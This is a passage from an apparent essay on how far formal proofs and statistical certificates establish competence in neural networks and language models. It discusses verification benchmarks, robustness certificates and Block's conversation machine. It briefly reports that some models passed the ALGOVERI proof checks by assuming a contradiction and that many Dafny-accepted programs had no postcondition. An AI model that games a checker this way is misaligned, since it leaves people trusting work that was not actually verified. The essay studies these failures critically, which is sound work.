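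Software can check that a statement has not changed since people accepted it. Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator, a program that accepts a proof only if its statement, and every definition the statement depends on, is identical to a trusted copy. This stops a prover from substituting an easier theorem, but Comparator does not check whether the trusted copy expresses what people meant. Software translated the 17 problems in their benchmark that lacked a Lean version, and Bloom reviewed each translation himself.

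It also helps if someone other than the prover writes the statement beforehand. In 2026, formal proofs of statements already in the Lean collection confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials. For the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI used the collection's statement with only technical changes. Neither result relied on a statement written to suit the proof, although the collection's statements could still contain mistakes.

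Sometimes the check leads people to change the informal problem instead. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős posed some problems unclearly and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Problem 978 asked whether infinitely many values of a polynomial have no divisor of the form p^(k−2), where p is prime and k is a given whole number. If one such power divides every value, the answer is trivially no. After several attempts to formalise it, the question now excludes that case and requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two.

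## How far a guarantee extends beyond the inputs it covers

A specification can be strong and faithful and still cover too few inputs. The fourth premise requires it to cover the inputs on which a system would exercise the competence. How close a guarantee comes to this depends on its kind:

- A regional guarantee covers every input in a stated set, such as all images within ε of a given one.
- A statistical guarantee covers at least a stated share of the inputs from some distribution. It comes with a level of confidence because it relies on a sample.
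- A per-output guarantee covers one answer that the system has just given.

Facts about how a network computes can sometimes extend a proof beyond the region of inputs it covers. Adding the same number to both inputs of x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) adds that number to the output, and multiplying both inputs by a positive number multiplies the output by it. A proof for inputs between 0 and 1 therefore holds for every pair of numbers. For example, subtracting 4 from both 4 and 93 and dividing by 89 gives 0 and 1. The network returns 1 for these inputs, and multiplying by 89 and adding 4 gives 93. Bollig's untidy network lacks the scaling property, since its output for two zeros is not zero. Image classifiers rarely have such symmetries, so the size of the region matters a great deal for them.

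### The share of possible images inside a ball

An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so each possible image is a point in a cube with 784 dimensions. Within a ball of radius 0.1, each pixel can vary over a range of at most 0.2, and less if its value is close to 0 or 1. The ball therefore fills at most

0.2^784 ≈ 10^−548

of the cube. Proofs around all 60,000 training images would together cover at most 6 × 10^−544 of it. Full coverage is realistic only when there are few inputs. Boxes of this size fit five to a side, so 25 of them cover every input of the maximum network, and 3,125 would cover a cube with five dimensions, the number of inputs to an ACAS Xu network. MNIST would need 5^784.

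These figures make the proofs look worse than they are. At a random point in the cube, each pixel's brightness is unrelated to its neighbours', so the image looks like television static. Almost all of the cube is such noise, which a digit classifier doesn't need to label. Even a specification that covered every recognisable digit might cover only a negligible share of the cube. The share of new handwritten digits that fall inside a verified ball is therefore a better measure than volume.

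Balls around known inputs also cover new inputs poorly. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, compared all pairs of MNIST images with the same label. The usual distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel, so a single pixel that is ink in one image and background in the other puts them far apart. For every digit, even the closest pair was much more than 0.05 apart, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition, so proofs at that radius around the training images would have covered none of the test images.

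Larger balls do not solve the problem, because the networks are not robust that far out. In one example, a network labeled an altered image as an 8, although it was only 0.2 away from a training image of a 1. A genuine 1 from the test set was much further from that training image.

### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues proposed describing the region by which of the network's ReLUs are on (output positive) and which are off (output zero). The maximum network has one ReLU, which is on exactly when x1 is greater than x2. The inputs that turn it on form a triangle covering half of the input square, a shape that no box around a point could match.

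One specification for a digit classifier with 256 ReLUs in each layer uses each digit's activation pattern, which lists the ReLUs that were on for at least a share δ of that digit's training images and those that were off for at least a share δ. For the digit 1, the specification requires the network to answer "1" for any input, not only training images, that puts all the listed ReLUs into their listed states. Fixing those states also leaves a verifier fewer ReLUs to split into on and off cases.

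Lowering δ makes the list longer, so fewer images match it. For the digit 1, the test images matched as follows:

| δ | Images of a 1 that match (of 1,135) | Images of other digits that match (of 8,865) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

The verifier Marabou proved that every input matching the pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99 receives the label 1. This proof covers 84% of the unseen 1s, while balls cover none of them. The patterns for the other digits matched between 71% and 82% of their own test images, but Geng and colleagues report such a proof only for the digit 1. They also proved, for all ten digits, that no input can match two patterns at δ = 0.99. At δ = 1.00, they could construct inputs that matched any two patterns.

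The researchers suggest that the pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but it defines only what one particular network classifies as a 1, and it cannot be stated for a network with different ReLUs. The proof connects the network's internal state to its answer, and it would still be valid if many 7s produced the same state. The evidence that they don't comes from testing. The proof also adds little for a single new image, because checking whether the image matches the pattern requires running the network, which already gives the answer.

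Combining patterns with balls raises a similar difficulty. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images for which the competition's robustness property was false. They proved that, for six of these, the label stays the same within a radius of 0.3 as long as the altered image also matches the pattern. The guarantee reaches further only because this condition excludes the altered images that the network still misclassifies. The method was less successful on small colour images. At a radius of 0.12 and δ = 0.90, it worked for three of seven, and each proof ruled out only one wrong label.

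### What 250 correct answers establish

Even guarantees based on activation patterns are not feasible for language models. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods that analyse a network's weights do not scale to these models, lose too much precision, and need weights that companies keep private. Even a better verifier could almost never show that a model always behaves correctly, because attackers can usually find some prompt that makes it fail. Researchers therefore estimate how often a model behaves correctly.

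Suppose someone draws 250 prompts independently from a distribution and a model answers all of them correctly. If its true success rate on that distribution is p, the probability of a perfect run is p^250. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.988.

The one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 98.8%, because a perfect run would have a probability below 5% at any lower rate. The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound above the true rate in at most 5% of repeated uses. The standard two-sided version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, splits the 5% between an upper and a lower bound, so its lower bound here is 98.5%.

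The bound does not depend on the number of possible prompts, so 250 random draws are as informative about a quadrillion prompts as about a million. But a bound of 98.8% still allows one failure in every 84 prompts. Raising it to 99.9% takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and 99.9999% takes about 3 million. If a phrase that always causes a failure occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 250 has a 97.5% chance of missing it.

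The same method applies to the evidence about activation patterns. None of the 8,865 test images of other digits matched the pattern for a 1 at δ = 0.99. If those images are a random sample, then with 95% confidence at most about one in 3,000 similar images matches it.

The bound on the failure rate extends to a different distribution of prompts only if the two distributions are suitably related. For example, if no prompt is more than twice as likely in the new distribution as in the old one, the failure rate can at most double, so the bound rises from 1.2% to 2.4%. The bound does not cover prompts that the old distribution never produces. If these make up 10% of the new prompts and the rest follow the old distribution, the guaranteed success rate falls to 0.9 × 98.8%, or about 89%. The bound also does not hold against an attacker, who can deliberately choose prompts that make the system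 fail.

Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, defines a logic whose possible worlds are datasets, so the statement "the classifier fails on at most 5% of inputs" can be true in one world and false in another. Software can check the statement against any finite dataset, but the true distribution corresponds to an infinite one, which people can only sample. Sampling correctly is easy if a program generates the prompts, but nobody has a program that generates the questions people will ask next year. A certificate about an artificial distribution therefore supports a claim about real use only if that distribution resembles the real one.

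### Certifying "knowledge comprehension"

Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) used this approach in *QuaCer-C* to certify what they called the "knowledge comprehension" of language models. They started from Wikidata5m, a network of about five million Wikipedia entries joined by labelled relations. A program follows a random path through the entries and turns it into a question. For example, "Chandler Bing → (actor) → (birth date) → ?" asks for the birth date of Matthew Perry, who played Chandler Bing. The prompt includes passages that contain the facts needed to answer.

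The first version tested five models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on 50 parts of the network, and another language model graded the answers. The average bounds on the success rate ranged from 0.47–0.57 for Mistral-7B to 0.55–0.65 for Llama-13B. The program drew prompts until the interval was narrow enough or it had drawn 500 prompts. The Clopper–Pearson formula assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so it does not strictly guarantee 95% confidence under this stopping rule.

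A later version used exactly 250 prompts for each certificate, switched to multiple-choice questions, and added questions from PrimeKG, a medical database. Each part of Wikidata5m could produce about 3 × 10^15 different questions on average, far too many to try. Some prompts also contained distractors, passages about entities that have the right kind of relation but are not on the path. The average bounds for four of the models, all from 2024, were:

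| Model | General questions | General, with distractors | Medical questions | Medical, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.92–0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80–0.89 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 0.54–0.66 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Llama (1B) | 0.30–0.41 | 0.22–0.33 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.39–0.52 |

These results support comparisons between models. On the general questions, GPT-4o's lower bounds are higher than the upper bounds of both smaller models, with and without distractors. But these bounds are averages over many certificates, so a model's success rate on a particular topic may lie well outside the interval shown.

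The certificates measure less than the name "knowledge comprehension" suggests. The model is prompted to give an option number and a short reason, but the marking program checks only the number. A model can therefore succeed with a bad reason or a lucky guess, and guessing alone would be right 20% of the time if the questions have five options, like the worked examples in the prompt. It can also fail by giving the right answer in the wrong format. A model trained on Wikipedia may be able to answer some questions without reading the passages, such as who played Chandler Bing. Scores drop when distractors are added, which is some evidence that the models do use the passages, but also shows how easily irrelevant text misleads them.

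The success rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Chaudhary and colleagues told a Phi-3 model with 3 billion parameters to work through each question step by step, its average bounds rose from 0.34–0.46 to 0.45–0.57 with no change to its weights. Even if an ability is just reliable success under suitable conditions, the original certificate measured success under conditions that held the model back.

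The published version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), uses the narrower term "reading comprehension", which suits the design better because the passages contain the answers. The design still does not separate reading from memory. The most accurate description of the result is a success rate on generated multiple-choice questions with a particular prompt.

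Statistical certificates can also establish that a system usually fails. *Lumos* presents a programming language for defining distributions of prompts, and uses it to test Qwen-VL, a model that processes images and text, on driving scenes. For right turns in the rain, the model's answers were incorrect or unsafe at least 90% of the time. This is reason enough not to let it drive in those conditions, whatever causes the failures.

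Another test in *Lumos* combined sampling with a proof about each prompt. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one reply does not show what else it might have written. For each sampled prompt, a verifier called Beaver bounded the probability, over all the model's possible replies, that it would reveal a private email address. With 95% confidence, the model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing the address when given a prompt from a distribution designed to extract it.

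### Certified answers that are wrong

For a per-output guarantee, a certifier takes each input the classifier has labelled and calculates a radius within which no change to the input would change the label, so nobody has to choose regions or distributions in advance. As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, this radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Researchers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an altered input that fools the classifier, but that description is accurate only if the original label is right. Researchers can check the label on labelled test images, but the user of a deployed classifier usually can't.

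Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labels it "dog". If the altered picture lies far enough inside the region of images labelled "dog", the certifier will approve the label. The certificate then guarantees that no small change to the picture, including one back towards the original, will change the wrong label.

Randomised smoothing, a common way to certify large classifiers, shows why the certificate cannot detect the error. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. The certified radius is

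r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)),

where σ is the size of the noise, a is a lower bound on the share of copies with the winning label, and b is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If a is 0.75 and b is 0.25, the radius is about 0.67σ. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so the method certifies every answer of a classifier that always returns the same label, as Cullen and colleagues note.

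They conclude that users currently get reliable information only when a certificate is missing, which means a small change to the input might alter the answer. They also argue that certificates can help attackers by revealing where adversarial examples cannot be, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Their conclusion may be too pessimistic when nobody is attacking. If tests on labelled images found that certified answers were right much more often than uncertified ones, a certificate would be useful evidence that the answer for a new image from the same source is right. This statistical guarantee would not cover an attacker's images. Certified accuracy is not enough to calculate it, because it leaves out wrong answers that receive certificates.

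For some tasks, people can verify individual answers. They can check an answer to the maximum problem against the strong specification, for example, or run a proof checker on a mathematical proof. Such a check makes that answer trustworthy however the system found it, but it does not show whether the system would succeed on the next input.

### Networks that steer a system over time

A controller's outputs affect the inputs it receives later, so a guarantee about each output can hold throughout a dangerous sequence. Suppose another aircraft is directly ahead, and a collision-avoidance network keeps alternating between "weak left" and "weak right". Every advisory meets the requirement never to answer "clear of conflict" in this situation, but the turns cancel out and the aircraft continues towards the other one.

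Closed-loop verification analyses the network together with equations for the system it controls. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, calculates every state that could follow one step later, and repeats the calculation from that new set. The system is safe for the period covered if none of these sets contains a dangerous state.

For a simple example, let x be a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, with negative values to the left. The network

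0.5 × ReLU(−x) − 0.5 × ReLU(x)

outputs a correction of −0.5x, so the next position is x − 0.5x = 0.5x. A vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within a millimetre of it after ten steps. Plain intervals cannot prove even that it stays within 1 metre. They put the position in [−1, 1] and the correction in [−0.5, 0.5], and add these as if they were independent, which gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The interval becomes half as wide again at each step, and after ten steps it reaches almost 58 metres either side. A closed-loop verifier therefore has to track how quantities depend on each other from one step to the next, as well as from layer to layer.

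*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2025) describes a friendly competition in which five verification tools worked on 12 benchmarks. One tool, immrax, represented the problems differently from the others, which led to different results on two benchmarks, a single pendulum and the control of a body's orientation. Valid proofs about two different models of a pendulum can reach different conclusions, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that any tool was unsound. But someone who relies on a result needs to know which model it applies to.

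Closed-loop proofs can support the fourth premise, unlike proofs about separate outputs, because they can establish which inputs the network will receive as well as what it does with them. In the lane example, every position between −1 and 1 leads to one between −0.5 and 0.5, so the vehicle never leaves the range that the proof covers. This depends on the equations being right, because a gust of wind that they leave out could still push the vehicle more than a metre from the centre.

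## How verified program synthesis is scored, and whose competence the score measures

In verified program synthesis, a language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification. The proof is about the program, not the model. Researchers count how many tasks a model completes and treat the total as a measure of its ability. That total depends on how much of each task the model had to do, how good the specifications were, and what help the model had.

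### Tests as specifications

Most programming benchmarks use tests instead of proofs. A set of tests is a specification with a very narrow precondition, since it covers only the tested inputs, and it usually allows only one output for each. Tests are too weak if a program can pass them and still go wrong on other inputs, and too strict if they reject programs that do what the task asked.

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, had weak tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is your code generated by ChatGPT really correct?*, added many more to make HumanEval+. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had a recent model, Claude Opus 4.7, write ten programs for each task. Of the 1,640 programs, 1,519 (92.6%) passed the original tests and 1,270 (77.4%) passed HumanEval+. At least 249 programs therefore had faults that only the added tests revealed.

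The opposite problem affected SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require an error message with specific wording that the task never mentions. The percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that models often failed, but those 82 problems alone are 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training.

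### Specification, program and proof

A benchmark for verified synthesis may ask a model to write the specification, the program, the proof, or all three. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, compared these demands on 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, two websites for programming exercises and contests. The programs are in the language Rust, and a verifier called Verus checks the proofs. GPT-5.5, which had the highest end-to-end score of ten models, had one attempt at each problem:

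| The model receives | It must write | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Description in English | Program | 97.5% |
| Description and specification | Program | 84.5% |
| Specification | Program | 77.4% |
| Description | Specification | 57.2% |
| Specification and program | Proof | 13.8% |
| Description | All three | 6.8% |

For the proof, the model must supply loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop) and any lemmas that Verus cannot find by itself. The median reference proof is 94 lines long, compared with 33 for the median program. Multiplying the separate success rates for specification, program and proof gives 7.7%, close to the 6.8% success rate for all three together. Proofs were thus the main reason complete solutions were rare.

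GPT-5.5 did worse at programming when given a formal specification in addition to the English description. A common mistake was copying number types from the specification into the program, even though Verus allows those types only in specifications. The program then fails to compile even if its algorithm is correct. Firestone's warning about failures that hide competence applies here, since a model can know how to solve a problem and still lose the point for using the wrong number type.

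Xie and colleagues check the specifications partly by testing. A model's precondition must be provably equivalent to the reference one. Current models can't reliably prove that postconditions are equivalent, so a tool called Post2Exe turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on pairs of inputs and outputs. The program should accept the correct pairs and reject the deliberately wrong ones. The same tool found 60 incomplete postconditions in drafts of the benchmark. In one problem, the task was to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 for both if the number was absent, but the draft specification also accepted −9 and −8 for an absent number.

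### Scores when the specification is given

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The model receives a specification and writes both the program and the proof, usually with five attempts and the checker's error messages between attempts. At least one of nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, while the best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of the successes by hand. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language, so in about a quarter of the sample the model had solved a different task from the intended one.

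The three rates do not show how much harder Lean is than Dafny, because the tasks differ between languages. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, wrote matching specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in all three. With up to 15 rounds of repair, Gemini-3 Flash produced these results:

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts the program | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
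| It also uses the requested algorithm | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

Another language model judged whether each program used the requested algorithm. Some of the rejected programs had bypassed the proof, for example by assuming a contradiction. Others used a simpler algorithm than the one requested, which even a strong specification of the output cannot prevent. Bubble sort and merge sort return the same sorted list of numbers, so a specification that allows only that list accepts both. This step halved GPT-5.3 Codex's success rate in Lean, from 23.4% to 11.7%.

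*VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of 189 tasks in Lean, also covers specifications, programs and proofs. Zhao and colleagues cite a report by the company Harmonic that 10% of its specifications contain errors. More recent scores for VERINA and AlgoVeri come from Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, who gave the models the specifications and told them which algorithm or speed to aim for. They compared three ways of working in Lean and added a benchmark of their own, Lean4Commit0, based on 108 real software libraries:

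| Benchmark and model | No set strategy | Program first, then proof | Program and proof planned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 67.7% | 77.2% |
| VERINA, Gemini 3 Pro | 59.3% | 60.8% | 72.0% |
| AlgoVeri, Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.0% | 40.3% | 48.1% |
| Lean4Commit0, Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 17.6% | 22.2% |

Planning a program and its proof together helps because equivalent programs can need very different proofs. One program finds the maximum of a list by comparing the first number with the maximum of the rest, and its proof can follow the same steps. Another goes through the list and keeps a running maximum, so its proof needs a more general lemma that covers every starting value of the running maximum. A model that chooses the second program before planning the proof may fail to prove it correct.

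Li and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance may explain a few points of difference, but joint planning scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For Gemini 3 Pro on VERINA, changing only the instructions raised the score by at least 11 points.

Scores on Lean4Commit0 are low partly because each library counts as a single task, with about five functions and five theorems. A system with a 75% chance of completing each of five independent parts would complete all five only 24% of the time.

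### When the reference specification is wrong

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about specifications. For each of 161 problems, the model must write a specification and prove in Lean that it is equivalent to a reference. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. At first, no system completed more than one problem.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with newer agents, better tools and more time. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 problems. The researchers also judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be flawed, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 15 problems, the reference used "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". With this error, a specification meant to require "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" would require the list not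 to be empty, which no program can ensure. Completing two other problems would require settling open mathematical conjectures.

Claude wrote what seemed to be valid specifications for 159 of the 161 problems, but it proved only 67 equivalent to the reference. In 13 problems, the English description had more than one sensible reading, and none of Claude's specifications matched the reading in the reference. When the researchers let Claude use its own specifications instead, it completed 151 of the 157 problems that had no other defects. The agents judged whether these specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's results. The score of 59 underestimates Claude's ability because some of the failures it counts came from other people's mistakes, while the score of 151 depends on Claude's own judgement of what the task meant.

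The equivalence test can also accept bad specifications. Let P(f, x) mean that program f satisfies the reference specification on input x, and let Q(f, x) mean the same for the model's specification. CLEVER asks for a proof that, for every program f,

P(f, x) holds for all x if and only if Q(f, x) holds for all x.

If no program can meet either specification, both sides are false for every f, so the statement is true and the two specifications count as equivalent, even if they are unrelated. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately for each input, or requiring an example program that meets each one.

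### Verified programs without a postcondition

A program can also pass verification with no requirement on its output. Vempaty and colleagues tested 1,640 HumanEval programs from their reproduction of a method by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition. Dafny had checked that these programs terminate and that their operations are well defined, but not that they return the right answer.

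The prompt is a likely cause. Claude followed the prompt's worked example, which has no postcondition and instead lists expected results that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs.

Vempaty and colleagues then applied a stricter check. A program passed only if at least one postcondition mentioned a function or condition defined in its separate specification file. They repeated the experiment on two sets of harder problems:

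| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs that pass the stricter check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Vempaty and colleagues warn that the stricter check tests a postcondition's form, not its meaning. It rejects a useful postcondition written directly in the program, such as "the result equals 2x", and accepts a named condition that is always true, so the 1.9% is not the share of programs with a meaningful proof. The 94.7% is better evidence, because a proof with no postcondition cannot establish what a program returns. They blame the use of verifier acceptance as a score, not the method, which did not ask for postconditions. Most of the programs passed the tests, but at least 355 of the 1,625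 that Dafny accepted failed HumanEval+.

On HumanEval, the pass rate was 14 percentage points lower for programs with a postcondition than for those without. Claude may have written postconditions more often for harder problems, so this gap does not show that writing specifications makes programs worse.

Vempaty and colleagues have an interest in the result because they built a rival system, VCG. They developed the stricter check for VCG, which passes by design because it discards any component that fails. In an audit before they added the check, about 27% of the components that Dafny accepted failed it. All of their main results also come from one model, Claude Opus 4.7.

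The check did not make VCG's programs reliable. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed hidden tests. A specification can name the right condition and still define it badly. In an example from the paper, a condition called MaxCorrect requires only that the result not be negative, so a program may return 0 as the maximum of 5, 3 and 7. Vempaty and colleagues do not attribute all the failures to bad specifications. Errors in the translation to Rust, in the software that ran the tests or in the tests themselves could also be responsible.

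Even correct programs often had doubtful specifications. On the LeetCode problems from VeriContest, 1,316 of VCG's programs were verified and passed the tests. Only 535 of these (41%) also passed VeriContest's checks on their specifications.

### From 14% to every problem

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports proofs for every VeriContest problem. Its tool, Rust-Prover, translates the Rust programs and specifications into Lean. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, which cover 1,007 problems. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and 71% passed on the first official check.

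This result is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 13.8%, because Claude Opus 5.5 is a newer model and its agents could submit each proof up to 40 times, run Lean freely between submissions and consult other accepted proofs. To separate these effects, the researchers gave Claude the original task in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Those reference proofs had been public since May 2026, so Claude may have seen them in training. The theorems had no earlier Lean proofs, but Claude might have remembered useful ideas from the Verus versions.

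The researchers were testing their own tool, and the proofs are about the tool's Lean translations of the Rust programs. They ran the translations for 105 problems on 19,555 test cases and found no difference from the Rust programs. They also tested or reviewed the translated specifications and found none that was wrong or weaker than the original.

### The program, the model and the checker

A proof that a program meets a strong and faithful specification of sorting shows that this program sorts. The program runs without the model that wrote it, as lean-zip runs without its ten agents, and the proof doesn't show what the model will write next. A claim about the model has to rest on the model's success rate over many tasks. That rate is a statistical guarantee at best, and it often measures the model working with a checker rather than alone.

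Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a correct program for a certain problem. A perfect checker accepts every correct program and rejects every wrong one. If the model makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993.

Together, the model and the checker solve the problem 99.3% of the time. Without the checker, the same model would give the user 500 programs with no way to tell which were correct, and one picked at random would be right 1% of the time.

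The calculation assumes that every attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. If a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, 500 attempts leave its score at 1%. Real models seem to lie between these extremes. On a sample of 200 VeriContest problems, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable proof 10.5% of the time in one attempt. If it had the same independent chance on every problem, ten attempts would raise this to 67%. Xie and colleagues observed 20.5%, so the model mostly failed on the same problems each time.

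An imperfect checker changes the result more seriously. Let c be the chance that an attempt is correct, and w the chance that it is wrong but meets the specification anyway. If the system returns the first program that the checker accepts, that program is correct with probability

c / (c + w).

With c at 1% and w at 9%, nine out of ten accepted programs are wrong. More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts a program, but they do not lower this proportion. Weak specifications, which Silva and colleagues found to be common in two benchmarks, are therefore especially misleading when a model keeps trying until a program passes.

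### Search as an ability

One reply is that searching with a checker is itself an ability. A mathematician who discards nine approaches before finding one that works has still proved the theorem. On this view, the model and checker together can solve the problem, even though the model alone usually fails.

An extreme case shows the difficulty with this reply. A program that wrote out every possible text in order would eventually produce a proof of every provable theorem, and a perfect checker would identify each proof. It seems wrong to credit this program with mathematical ability, since only the checker distinguishes proofs from other text.

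Real models differ from the extreme case in how much they search. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 150 lines of Lean to prove that a program reverses the digits of a number, and needed three official checks. If each line had only ten possible versions, there would be 10^150 candidate proofs. A model that found a correct proof of this length once in a hundred attempts would have excluded almost all of them, so even a 1% success rate can be evidence of considerable ability.

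Comparisons between models that use the same checker also suggest that the score depends largely on the model. Xie and colleagues let models revise failed proofs in response to error messages from Verus. GPT-5.5 reached 48.5% with ten rounds of revision, compared with 20.5% with ten independent attempts. GLM-4.7-Flash remained at 2.5% with the same checker and the same kind of feedback. Serbanuta and colleagues found a similar contrast on ten theorems in Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all ten at each of five effort settings, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts.

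Anyone reporting a score should therefore state the model, the checker and the number of attempts that produced it. Readers can rely on the combined success rate for similar tasks if they will use the model with the same checker and a similar number of attempts, but they need the success rate for one attempt if they will ask the model for a single answer that nobody checks.

### Models that prove each answer

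Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models that prove their own correctness*, make the proof part of the answer. They train a model to answer a question and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. One of their tasks is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 30 and 42, the model could answer 6 and add the equation

3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6.

The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides the left side of the equation, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

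This method gives separate guarantees about the verifier and the model. The verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the input and whichever model produced it, so an accepted answer is reliable even if the model usually fails. The model's success rate is only an average over some distribution of inputs, so the model may fail on inputs of a different kind. The method works only for tasks where a verifier can recognise a correct answer.

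Mathematicians can use proof checkers in a similar way. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Readers of a result with a Lean proof have to trust Lean and the formal statement, but not the model. The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that OpenAI warns the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The number of correct results does not give the model's success rate, which also depends on how many problems it tried and how many attempts it made at each.

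## Arguments that correct behaviour is not yet knowledge of the rule

If the first four premises hold, the system gives the right answer whenever anyone uses it for the task. The fifth premise is that this is enough for competence. Several philosophers have argued that it isn't, because two systems can behave identically for very different reasons.

### A table and a comparator

An 8-bit number is a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of them. A system can find the larger number in any pair by storing all 65,536 answers in a table. Given 200 and 57, it looks up that pair and outputs the stored answer, 200. At one byte per entry, the table takes 64 kilobytes.

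A comparator is a circuit that reads both numbers in binary, starting from the leading digit. At the first digit where they differ, the number with the 1 is larger, and a switch passes that number to the output. For example, 200 is 11001000 and 205 is 11001101. They first differ at the sixth digit, where 205 has the 1. If the numbers are equal, the switch passes x1.

Both systems meet the strong specification of the maximum for every pair. A verifier could prove this for the table by checking each entry. No further test of their answers could tell the systems apart, because there are no other inputs to try. Yet only the comparator seems to work out which number is larger. If competence requires something like that, the table is a counterexample to the fifth premise.

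### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument about conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He attacked the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This view refines the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Under the refined view, the machine must have sensible replies to everything the judge might have typed, as well as to what the judge did type, which is the kind of coverage a proof provides. Block also granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible", which in effect gave his opponents a faithful specification.

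Block then described a machine that meets this standard. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine how one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would reply. When the user types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and outputs its second sentence, B. If the user replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and outputs its fourth sentence. Every reply is sensible, but Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

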